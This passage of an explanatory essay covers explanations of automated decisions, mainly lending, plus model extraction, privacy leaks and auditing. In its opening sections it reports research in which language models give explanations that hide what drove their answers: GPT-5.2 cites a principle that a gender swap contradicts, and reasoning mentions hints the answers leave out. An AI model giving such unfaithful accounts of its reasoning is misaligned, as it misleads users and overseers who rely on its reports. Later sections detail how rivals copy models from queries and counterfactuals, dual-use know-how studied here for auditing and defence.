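The prediction test gives more favourable results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other models saw each answer, both with and without the first model's explanation, and predicted what it would answer for someone who differed from the original person in at most two respects.

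The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, so they were useful but left most of the errors in place.

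Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors answered wrongly after reading them. The largest models had rates of roughly 6% to 9%, lower than those of the smallest open-weight models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered into the men.

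In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both human participants and judge models predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanation. The weaker judge model improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. Hong and Roth tested older models on general-knowledge questions, and the gain depended on how they altered the questions.

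Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues concluded that they do, because a model's own explanation helped predict its behaviour better than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. They also trained models to write open-ended explanations of unexpected behaviour. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. Self-explanations may be more useful for ordinary decisions than for the unusual ones that people most want explained.

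### When the company withholds the reasoning

Written reasoning is useful to outsiders only if they can read it. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it would show users a summary of its o1 model's reasoning and keep the full text hidden. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. It argued that the text is useful for monitoring only if the model has not been trained to make it follow company policy or please users, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

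In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as stopping rivals from training their models on the reasoning. As someone who builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, confirms that customers pay for the hidden text and can request only a summary of it.

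Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. According to its guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the full reasoning, and customers can get only a summary written by a different model. On most recent models, they get no summary unless they ask for one. The guide says that withholding the full reasoning prevents misuse. *Preserved thinking* says more specifically that the company encrypts the reasoning to stop others from training models on it without permission.

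These measures also affect testing. On some recent Claude models, a customer who edits an earlier message must discard the reasoning that followed it, or the service returns an error. A tester can still submit a fresh letter with a different name, but cannot change one message in a long exchange and keep everything else the same. On several models, the service may also refuse to include the internal reasoning in the answer.

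Outsiders who see only a model's answers can miss much of what its reasoning shows. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 replies in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in its reasoning but never in its answers, which Young could see because OpenAI released that model's weights. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI's hosted models, which do not provide the raw reasoning text, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

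A summary might preserve the important cause, but a customer cannot check it against the original. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI wants to keep the reasoning free of policy training, which is a good reason not to polish the text for the public but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor bound to secrecy.

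### What the lender can tell an applicant

If the lender rents its language model from a developer, it may never see the model's full reasoning. But the lender knows its own system prompt and what the applicant submitted, and it can test controlled edits with the exact settings it uses for real decisions. It is therefore much better placed than the applicant to find out what affected the decision.

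Suppose the lender resubmits the refused application 100 times and the model recommends refusal in 94 runs. When the lender changes only the number of missed payments, from two to one, the model recommends refusal in only 11. The lender can responsibly give the applicant both figures and say that, in its tests, the second missed payment made a large difference. It should also give the date and the model version, and admit that it relies on the developer's word that the model has not changed since the decision.

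The lender can also report what happened when it changed the applicant's name, but with 100 runs of each version, it would usually miss a difference of five percentage points. It cannot rule out causes it never tested.

The lender can use the model's own explanation, or a summary of its reasoning, as a list of possible causes to test, but should not present that text as the reason for the refusal. If the explanation mentions a short time at the address, for example, the lender can resubmit the same letter with a longer time and see whether the decision changes. The lender can then pass on the causes that these edits confirm.

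Repeated runs sometimes show that the decision was close to a coin toss. If the model refuses the same application in 55 runs and approves it in 45, no reason drawn from the letter fully explains the result. The lender should then tell the applicant that chance affected the decision and have a person make a new one.

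## Do these explanations tell the recipient anything reliable?

A lender that tests its own model still decides which results to put in the refusal letter, and the applicant usually has no way to check them. How much this matters depends on what each side wants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting cooperative if the provider and the recipient of an explanation share a goal. Engineers debugging their own model share a goal, as do the makers of skin cancer detection software and the doctors who use it. In an adversarial setting, the two sides' interests conflict. A refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

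People also give each other self-serving reasons, but those who deal with each other repeatedly can compare the reasons with what happens later, and anyone who gives false ones loses trust. A lender that deals with an applicant only once risks much less by giving a false reason.

### Many defensible explanations of one decision

The lender would not need to lie. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so every explanation depends on choices that an outsider can hardly prove wrong:

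- The operator chooses a method. For one person in a dataset about incomes, SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
- It chooses the method's settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood that LIME samples.
- It chooses among models of similar quality. On a diabetes dataset, a linear formula and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
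- It chooses SHAP's baseline. In an invented example with two groups, replacing one group with the whole population moved almost all the weight from one input to another.

Counterfactuals give an operator even more freedom to choose an explanation. On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. A lender could therefore pick whichever true statement was most convenient. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. These examples come from small public datasets and show how much freedom an operator can have, but not how often operators abuse it. Other researchers have shown that operators can shape explanations to hide what drives a model.

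Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner, such as a regulator, should test the decisions directly. To check whether the explanations relate to the model at all, the examiner must be able to query it. But an examiner who can query the model can also compare approval rates between groups without relying on anything the operator selected. Access to the code would let the examiner check that the operator had run SHAP properly, but not that SHAP was the right choice.

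This argument is strong when examiners can submit many queries, though explanations can still help them decide where to look, as in ExpGA's search for discriminatory cases. The advice doesn't help an applicant who cannot query the model at all.

### What an explanation rules out

A well-intentioned lender can also send an explanation that the applicant can learn nothing from about other cases. In the 30 November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues prove that this happens with all the main explanation methods if the model is allowed to be complex enough.

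Their definition starts from what the applicant already knows. Let *F* be the set of all scoring functions that the lender might be using, for example all weighted sums or all decision trees. The actual function is *f*, and the applicant's details are *x*₀. The score of 45 eliminates every function that would give this applicant a different score. The remaining set is

*F*_predict = all functions *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀)

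An explanation may eliminate more of them, leaving

*F*_explain = all functions *g* in *F*_predict for which the same explanation would be correct

The explanation is informative if, for other applicants drawn at random, it has a nonzero probability of ruling out some combination of their scores that the score of 45 alone would have allowed. This differs from faithfulness, because a letter that only repeats "your score is 45" is perfectly faithful but rules out no further combinations.

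How much an applicant can learn from an explanation depends heavily on what they already know about the lender's formula. Suppose they know that it is a weighted sum of income, missed payments and years at the address. A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score for each input at the applicant's own values. If the slopes are 2, −15 and 3 and the applicant's score is 45, the applicant can work out the whole formula and therefore everyone's score. But suppose they know only that the formula is within a hundredth of a point of a weighted sum, so it may contain tiny ripples. The ripples hardly affect anyone's score, but the slope on the side of a ripple could be almost anything, so the applicant can't conclude anything about anyone else's score with certainty from the three slopes.

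Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other methods. In the table, the depth of a decision tree is the largest number of tests it applies before giving an answer.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | The slope has a limit and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
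| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the score can change only gradually and the operator gives the counterfactual's score |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex functions. SHAP values, for example, depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or invented people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep all of these fixed and still give any scores to a random group of other people. For the same reason, collecting more explanations doesn't help. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that anchors don't overlap.

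Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for complex models. The first is a counterfactual that the lender can prove is the closest approved case to the applicant, which means that anyone closer would also be refused. Practical search methods rarely provide this proof. The second is an anchor with a precision of exactly 100%, which means that everyone the rule covers would be refused. If the precision is 96%, any other person the rule covers could be among the 4% who get the loan.

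The definition of "informative" is easy to meet. A tree of depth three can give at most eight different scores, so once the applicant knows their own score, the tree could still give seven other people any scores. A counterfactual reduces that number to six, which is enough to count as informative. Günther and colleagues themselves call the property necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

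### Adding a limit to the letter

The positive results suggest that operators should include some information about the model's complexity with each explanation. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, who is 15 points short, that each extra €1,000 of income adds at most 2 points. The limit and the score are enough to show that a higher income alone cannot bring approval unless it rises by at least €7,500.

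If the lender also states that an income of €40,000 would have scored 65, and that the score changes by at most 2 points per €1,000 of income, then every income from €37,500 to €42,500 would score at least 60, which is enough. The original counterfactual, an income of €37,500 with a score of exactly 60, would not have guaranteed this for any other income.

Slopes become useful in a similar way. Suppose the letter gives a slope of 2 points per €1,000 at the applicant's present income, and the lender guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.1 with each further €1,000. After a rise of *h* thousand euros, the gain lies between 2*h* − 0.05*h*² and 2*h* + 0.05*h*². It therefore reaches 15 points somewhere between *h* ≈ 6.5 and *h* = 10, so the applicant needs an income of between about €36,500 and €40,000.

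The applicant would have to trust the lender about these limits. Lenders that use decision trees could not offer such limits, because a tree's score jumps at each dividing value. They could disclose the tree's depth instead, but modern credit models combine many trees. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit model built from several parts, and the part with the shallowest trees adds up 300 trees of depth three. A single tree that gave the same scores as that part might need a depth of up to 900. The positive result still holds at that depth, but it guarantees almost nothing in practice.

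The negative results also have limits. They concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and many of the functions that the proofs allow are unlikely to result from normal training. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future research. They also assume that inputs vary continuously, so nobody else ever matches a counterfactual exactly. But a refused applicant may care about exactly that match. If the model stays the same and the applicant reaches the stated values, the lender will approve the loan, however erratic the model is for other inputs.

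### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They worried most when the methods differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input counted for or against the result.

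The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They measured how similarly two methods ranked the inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. On a dataset about criminal defendants, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative scores for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more inputs, and stronger still for news texts. For images, the result depended on what counted as an input. LIME and SHAP, which both worked on patches of the picture, scored 0.90, but two gradient methods that worked on single pixels scored only 0.001.

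Disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the methods is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that methods often calculate different quantities, so asking which one is correct usually makes no sense. The lender's formula illustrates this:

| Input | LIME: change in score per unit | SHAP: contribution compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
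| Income (thousand euros) | +2 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −15 |
| Years at address | +3 | 0 |

LIME ranks missed payments first and income last, while SHAP ranks income first. All of their figures are correct, but they measure different quantities. LIME's figure for income is positive because earning more would raise the score, and SHAP's is negative because this applicant's income is below average. LIME's ranking also depends on the units. If the lender measured income in tens of thousands, LIME's figure would be +20 and income would come first there too. The applicant needs to know which quantity the letter reports, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for disclosing the assumptions behind such figures.

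Pratama and Tseng used SHAP to explain 100 of their credit model's predictions and LIME to explain 50. Overall, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two random lists of ten would share about six because the model had only 17 inputs. The methods did not clearly agree on the order. The correlation was 0.43, and chance alone could produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in five.

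Rankings from a single method can be much steadier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping numerical inputs into bands, as a lender might do with incomes. The size of SHAP's attributions shifted by up to 59 times the method's random variation, but the top three inputs stayed the same. The grouping would therefore have changed a letter that gave the numbers, but not one that listed only the three main reasons.

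### Checking explanations by pooling them

Applicants could pool their letters and check whether the explanations match the lender's decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters this would take. It treats a local explanation as a region around one person and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions for everyone in that region. The auditor counts how often the rule is wrong there.

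The number of letters grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all applicants in the smallest region. Anchors on data with few inputs can pass this test. For example, the lender's rule about an income of €30,000 or less and at least two missed payments covers 8% of applicants, so about 80 of 1,000 pooled letters would concern people covered by the rule. If the rule's precision is 96%, about three of these people would have got their loans.

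Explanations that fit a straight line near one case can apply to very few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with *d* inputs in which, for some of these explanations, either the line is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or the region contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With three inputs, that limit is one person in nine. With 20, it is less than one in a billion, so no group of applicants could collect enough letters to test the explanations. The example is artificial, with all cases lying on three nested spheres, and real credit data may be easier. SHAP falls outside this analysis because its attributions don't specify which other people they apply to.

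This limit applies to people who see only the cases that happen to arrive. An auditor with black-box access could invent applicants inside the region and submit them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think an auditor with greater access is the only solution. They add that an explanation can pass their check and still mislead. For example, a lender that always mentioned income and never the address would pass easily.

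### Enough to overturn a decision?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what evidence should lead an operator, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. For example, a lender might aim to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above a certain level. Refusing an applicant is then wrong if their true data justify a probability above that level.

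People often judge an explanation by common sense, so they would suspect an error in the model if LIME showed that asking for a larger loan would have raised a refused applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate for some case near the applicant's, so the refusal itself may still be correct. They reach much the same conclusion for counterfactuals and anchors. Most models make errors somewhere, so the lender could admit the error and stand by its decision.

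They consider three other kinds of evidence strong enough:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced any of 100 such models, of which 60 refuse the loan and 40 approve it. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong.
- The lender used incorrect data, and the correct data would change the result.
- The applicant has relevant evidence that the model doesn't take into account. A student accused of cheating, for example, could show earlier drafts of the essay.

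Incorrect data make the clearest case. If a clerk entered one missed payment twice, the corrected score is 60 and the lender has no reason to refuse. The applicant can show this with just a copy of the record and one new run of the model. Disagreement between models is weaker evidence, because a lender could reply that 60 out of 100 models support its decision. The disagreement still gives the applicant a good reason to ask for a human decision. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, and they do not address discrimination.

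### What people do with explanations

Experiments with people give mixed results. As described earlier, anchors helped students predict one model's behaviour better than LIME did, but not a second model's, and counterfactuals sometimes led career counsellors to slower plans.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of explanations each for predictions that a defendant would reoffend. Most participants had used explanation methods in their work. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose pairs with different levels of agreement, so this figure does not show how common disagreement is.

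The participants then said which explanation they would rely on, and why. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. If specialists cannot choose between two explanations, applicants are unlikely to do better.

Explanations can also make people less alert to errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly readable. Because the experiment tested readable models, it is only indirect evidence about post-hoc explanations.

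A language model can also introduce errors when it puts an explanation into words. Pratama and Tseng report that readers prefer explanations written by a language model to tables of numbers. They gave a small language model the four inputs that mattered most for one loan application and asked it to write the reasons. It described three of the four as raising the risk of default when the calculation showed that they lowered it. A single case with a small model doesn't show how often such errors happen, but an operator can find them by comparing each text with the numbers before sending it.

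### Explanations as grounds for a review

None of these experiments asked people who had been refused to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes the best case for using imperfect explanations to do so. It distinguishes the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to start a review. Explanations often fall short of the first standard but can meet the second.

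A single counterfactual can be enough if it changes only traits that the operator must not use. A candidate who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white has good reason to demand a review, even if a smaller change to another input would also have worked. Finding such a counterfactual may take many attempts, because changing race or gender alone might make no difference while changing both does. With five sensitive traits, there are 31 combinations to check, including each trait on its own.

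The applicant may also know something that makes an ordinary counterfactual important. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The statement that he would have got an interview with a better test score proves little by itself, but it is much stronger alongside reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work. The employers would not have known to look for this connection, and Behm might not have seen it himself.

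Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. The number is limited because too many answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Caseworkers would cost money, but the proposal addresses much of what Bordt and colleagues object to, because the operator no longer chooses which counterfactuals to disclose. Each answer is also a decision on a specific case, so it does not depend on the settings of an explanation method.

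The refused applicant and a caseworker would start by comparing the lender's record with the applicant's bank statements, which uses no queries. If the record was correct, they could use the first query to find out whether the lender would have approved the same application with ten years at the address. An approval would show that changing the time at the address was enough to change the result. An applicant who had recently immigrated could then ask for a review of whether the lender's address rule unlawfully disadvantages immigrants.

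## How much of a secret model do its answers and explanations give away?

An answer that helps an applicant can also help a rival reconstruct the hidden model or build a working copy of it. Operators often cite this risk, called model extraction, as a reason to explain less. The risk is real for the lender's formula, but explanations create only part of it.

### Copying the lender's formula

Suppose a rival can submit invented applications and the lender returns scores. Four queries are enough:

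| Income (thousand euros) | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 5 | 45 |
| 31 | 2 | 5 | 47 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 | 48 |

Each of the last three rows changes one input by one unit, so the differences from the first score give the weights 2, −15 and 3. The weighted inputs add up to the first score (60 − 30 + 15 = 45), so the formula's constant is zero. The rival still has to find the threshold by checking which scores lead to approval.

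Now suppose the lender returns only decisions but explains the refusal with the three counterfactuals from earlier. Written as income, missed payments and years, they are (37.5, 2, 5), (30, 1, 5) and (30, 2, 10). All three lie exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval. Because each change closes the same gap, one missed payment must count as much as €7,500 of income or five years at the address, which makes a year worth €1,500. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 : −15 : 3, and the lender approves whenever

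income − 7.5 × missed payments + 1.5 × years at address ≥ 30

The rival can't tell whether the real threshold is 60 or, with all the weights doubled, 120, but the decisions are the same either way. For someone with an income of €40,000, three missed payments and eight years at the address, the copied rule gives a score of 29.5 and the lender's rule gives 59, and both lead to a refusal.

A rival who can query the model freely could work out the rule without any explanation. If the boundary lies somewhere in an income range of €64,000, ten queries that each halve the range will locate it to within €63. Repeating the search with one missed payment, and again with six years at the address, gives three boundary points and nearly the same ratios as the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals therefore save the rival about 27 queries.

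Refused applicants can't query the model freely, but they can compare the letters they receive. Three people with suitably different histories could work out the same rule even if the lender mentioned only income to each of them.

### What the copier has to assume

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how many answers it takes to reveal a rule based on a weighted sum. With *p* inputs, *p* independent points on the decision boundary determine the rule. If the operator measures distance smoothly, for example by adding up squared differences, a single nearest counterfactual is enough, because the change it describes points straight at the boundary.

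In the lender's example, with squared, scaled differences as the distance, the nearest approved applicant had €3,900 more income, 0.29 fewer missed payments and eleven more months at the address. Dividing each change by the square of its scale (10, 1 and 4) gives a ratio of about 2 : 15 : 3. The recipient has to know the scales to do this. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that is not smooth, and for such distances Otto and colleagues' method normally needs *p* + 1 counterfactuals, or four for the lender. Counterfactuals with a safety margin, which survive small changes, double the number of queries.

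All of this assumes that the rule is a weighted sum, possibly converted into a probability, and that the counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary. The second assumption can fail because missed payments come only in whole numbers. If the threshold were 58, the letter would still list "one missed payment instead of two", but that change would overshoot the boundary by two points. Treating it as equal to the €6,500 income change would undervalue a missed payment by €1,000.

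If the formula is not a weighted sum, the errors can be larger. In the earlier variant, the lender deducts 12 more points from anyone with an income below €35,000 and at least two missed payments. The rival's first and third queries would then return 33 and 60, and the rival would conclude that a missed payment always lowers the score by 27 points, when for most people it lowers it by 15. More queries would expose the mistake, but a model with hundreds of inputs can contain many such interactions, and a copier doesn't know where to look for them.

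### Exact copies and working imitations

An exact copy of a model gives the same answer as the original for every possible input, while a working imitation agrees with it on most cases. Researchers usually report the share of test cases on which the two agree, but this can overstate how good the imitation is. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, a "copy" that refuses everyone agrees with it 80% of the time.

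In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models using only their predictions. They trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's online model-building services, then attacked them as outsiders. Because the services returned precise probabilities, they could copy some models by solving equations, as in the four-query example. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 for 1,000 queries.

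Later attacks used a model's explanations as well as its answers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks, including work by Milli and colleagues on gradients (2019) and by Aïvodji and colleagues on counterfactuals (2020).

| Study | What the copier received | Model | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Probabilities | Weighted sum predicting income | 1,485 | Same answer on every tested input |
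| Tramèr and colleagues | Probabilities | Decision tree for German Credit | 1,150 | Same answer on every tested input |
| Milli and colleagues | Gradients | Small network reading handwritten digits | 10 | 95% accuracy, which took 1,000 queries with answers alone |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Decisions and counterfactuals | Model predicting income | 1,000 | About 93% agreement |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models and the copiers' prior knowledge differ. Milli and colleagues did compare copying with and without gradients directly, and gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about 100. Oksuz and colleagues report that the saving shrinks for larger models. A 2024 attack on an image classifier needed 2.5 million gradient explanations to reach 81% accuracy, compared with 20 million queries without explanations.

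*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy decision trees and random forests exactly. Someone copying a tree starts with the whole range of possible inputs, takes the case in the middle and asks for the nearest case with a different answer. The difference between the two cases reveals a value at which the tree divides its inputs. The copier splits the range at that value and repeats the procedure in each part. When a part contains no case with a different answer, the copier knows the tree's answer everywhere in it.

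On single trees this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method. But it needs a service that returns the provably nearest counterfactual inside any region the copier names and reports when none exists, which is unusual. The worst case also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten dividing values per input can create 1,331 boxes with three inputs and more than 10²⁰ with 20.

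Imprecise counterfactuals prevent this kind of exact copying but still allow imitation. Khouna and colleagues trained imitations with two older methods and got better results with counterfactuals from an approximate search than with the exact nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

### How much the explanation itself adds

Testing whether explanations endanger a model requires comparing the same attack with and without them. Many studies changed the attack when they added explanations. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of changing the attack. It tested an existing attack, which uses LIME or SHAP to decide which inputs to vary next, on six datasets and five types of model.

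The rankings of inputs were almost useless to the copier. Following SHAP's ranking instead of picking inputs at random lowered the agreement by 0.16 percentage points on average, and following LIME's lowered it by 0.64.

LIME also reveals the edges of the four bands into which it sorts each numerical input by default. These edges gave the copier good values to try, and on data about crops they raised agreement by up to 41 points. The edges are quartiles of a set of typical cases and contain no information about the model. When Magara and colleagues calculated quartiles from the attacker's own data, they got about the same improvement, and for some models a single example of each crop was enough.

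They then built an attack that uses no explanations. With at most 1,000 queries, its copies agreed with the originals in 80.1% of cases on average, compared with 76.3% for the attack that used LIME. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary lists of important inputs add little to the risk that predictions already create, though it does not cover gradients or counterfactuals. The attackers also had realistic data, saw probabilities and knew what type of model they were copying. Even so, some copies were poor, with agreement of only 49.6% for a decision tree that read handwritten digits.

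An operator can also give away valuable information without revealing the whole model. Any rival who sees a letter that mentions ten years at the address learns that this lender counts address history. Limiting queries can't prevent that, because one letter is enough. The loss matters less if competitors already knew. For a fraud or spam filter, a single leaked threshold could be worse than a rough copy of the whole model, because fraudsters or spammers could stay just below it.

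### Training a rival language model on the answers

A rival can use a language model's answers more directly, as training material for its own model. This is called distillation. It imitates some of the original model's abilities but does not copy its weights.

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but did not publish it. In September, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers that those models had written.

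In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made more specific allegations. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. DeepSeek's 2025 reply predates these claims.

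Outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusations. Even if the records are accurate, they show only that someone collected answers, not how much a rival model gained from them. A resemblance between two models is even weaker evidence, since AI-written text is now common on the web. The companies withhold their models' full reasoning partly in response to this threat, which means honest testers can't see it either.

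### Personal data in explanations

Explanations can also reveal people's private data. Anyone who knows the lender's formula and its average applicant could work out the refused applicant's income from the SHAP values. Income contributed −20 points at 2 points per €1,000, so it must be €10,000 below the average of €40,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that estimate private inputs from the explanations of more complex models, including models on commercial services. The person doesn't have to be in the training data. A leaked refusal letter is enough, so the lender should protect its explanations as carefully as the applications.

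Other attacks try to determine whether someone was in the training data. In one test on home-equity credit data, an attacker could use the distance to the nearest counterfactual to identify 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. The method did little better than guessing on some other datasets.

Explanations can also let attackers infer traits such as race or sex, even when the model doesn't use them, because its other inputs are related to those traits. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested three defences: artificial training data, privacy-protecting training and added noise. The best result cut the attack's success by 49.47% while keeping the model and its explanations useful, so a considerable risk remains.

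### Defences and their cost to honest testers

A limit on queries makes copying harder, but it can hinder auditors more than copiers. Under a limit of 1,000 queries, Magara and colleagues' attack would work as described. An auditor could not compute even one LIME explanation at the default setting, which uses 5,000 queries, and would probably miss a rare fault. Copiers can also spread their queries over many accounts, which an auditor acting openly would not do.

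In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, copying a model took up to 100 times as many queries when it returned decisions instead of probabilities, but for several types of model the copies still matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. Returning only decisions also makes testing much harder, because they reveal something like the two-point penalty for foreigners only in pairs of test cases that score right next to the threshold. Rounding scores into bands of 20 points has much the same drawback.

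Adding noise has had mixed results against copying. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which simple noise in the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Counterfactuals with a formal privacy guarantee removed much of the copier's advantage. But a deliberately blurred counterfactual may give the applicant a target that doesn't lead to approval. If the operator adds noise to decisions, a single pair of test applications with different results no longer proves unequal treatment, and the tester needs hundreds of pairs to rule out chance.

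Sending each applicant one counterfactual instead of several reveals less of the model's decision boundary, but it lets the operator choose which input to mention. Withholding explanations altogether has a further weakness, because an attacker who can query the model can compute explanations independently, while an applicant with only one decision letter cannot.

Operators could avoid much of the conflict between explanation and secrecy by treating people differently according to their access. An applicant who receives one explanation of a real decision can learn little about a complex model, but a customer who can submit millions of invented cases can learn much more, even without explanations. Operators could give an identified auditor who is bound to secrecy a higher query limit and full scores.

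### Auditing with differences only

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes another approach, in which each query contains one person from each group and returns only the differences between the model's answers. Suppose an auditor submits a citizen and a foreigner to the lender. The reply is +1 if only the citizen gets the loan, −1 if only the foreigner does, and 0 if both get the same decision.

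The average reply equals the gap between the groups' approval rates. For the 1,000 pairs in the earlier paired test, it is (60 − 30)/1,000, or three percentage points. The two people in a pair do not have to be similar, as long as each group's members are typical of that group. A "bias probe" is a function that predicts these differences. The auditor learns it by drawing pairs at random and submitting only those on which the remaining candidate functions disagree. The probe can also show where the gap is largest, for example among people with low incomes.

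In tests on three public datasets, the method usually estimated the gap more accurately than the alternatives after 1,000 queries. An audit that successfully reconstructed the whole model could do better, but it also gave the auditor a copy of the model.

The protection against copying is weaker than it first appears. A reply of 0 hides whether the lender approved or refused both people, but +1 or −1 reveals both decisions. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding the smallest set of queries that identifies a model is computationally hard in general, but some models can still be easy to copy. An auditor free to choose any pair could always include someone with no income and ten missed payments, whom the lender is certain to refuse. Each reply would then reveal the decision on the other person, and about 30 queries would again reveal the lender's rule. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that unrestricted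 pairs can expose the whole of a simple rule like this. In their procedure, the auditor fixes in advance a scheme that produces the pairs, then chooses only which of those pairs to submit.

In an appendix, they suggest going further and letting the model's owner build the pool of possible queries. The owner would leave out queries that reveal too much about the model, and the auditor would choose the most informative of the rest. They did not test this version.

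An auditor who accepted such a pool would have to trust that it represents real applicants. The cases that expose the two-point penalty for foreigners lie next to the model's decision boundary, so they are also the most useful to someone trying to copy the model. The lender could justify removing them as protection against copying, and the audit would then find no effect of the penalty.

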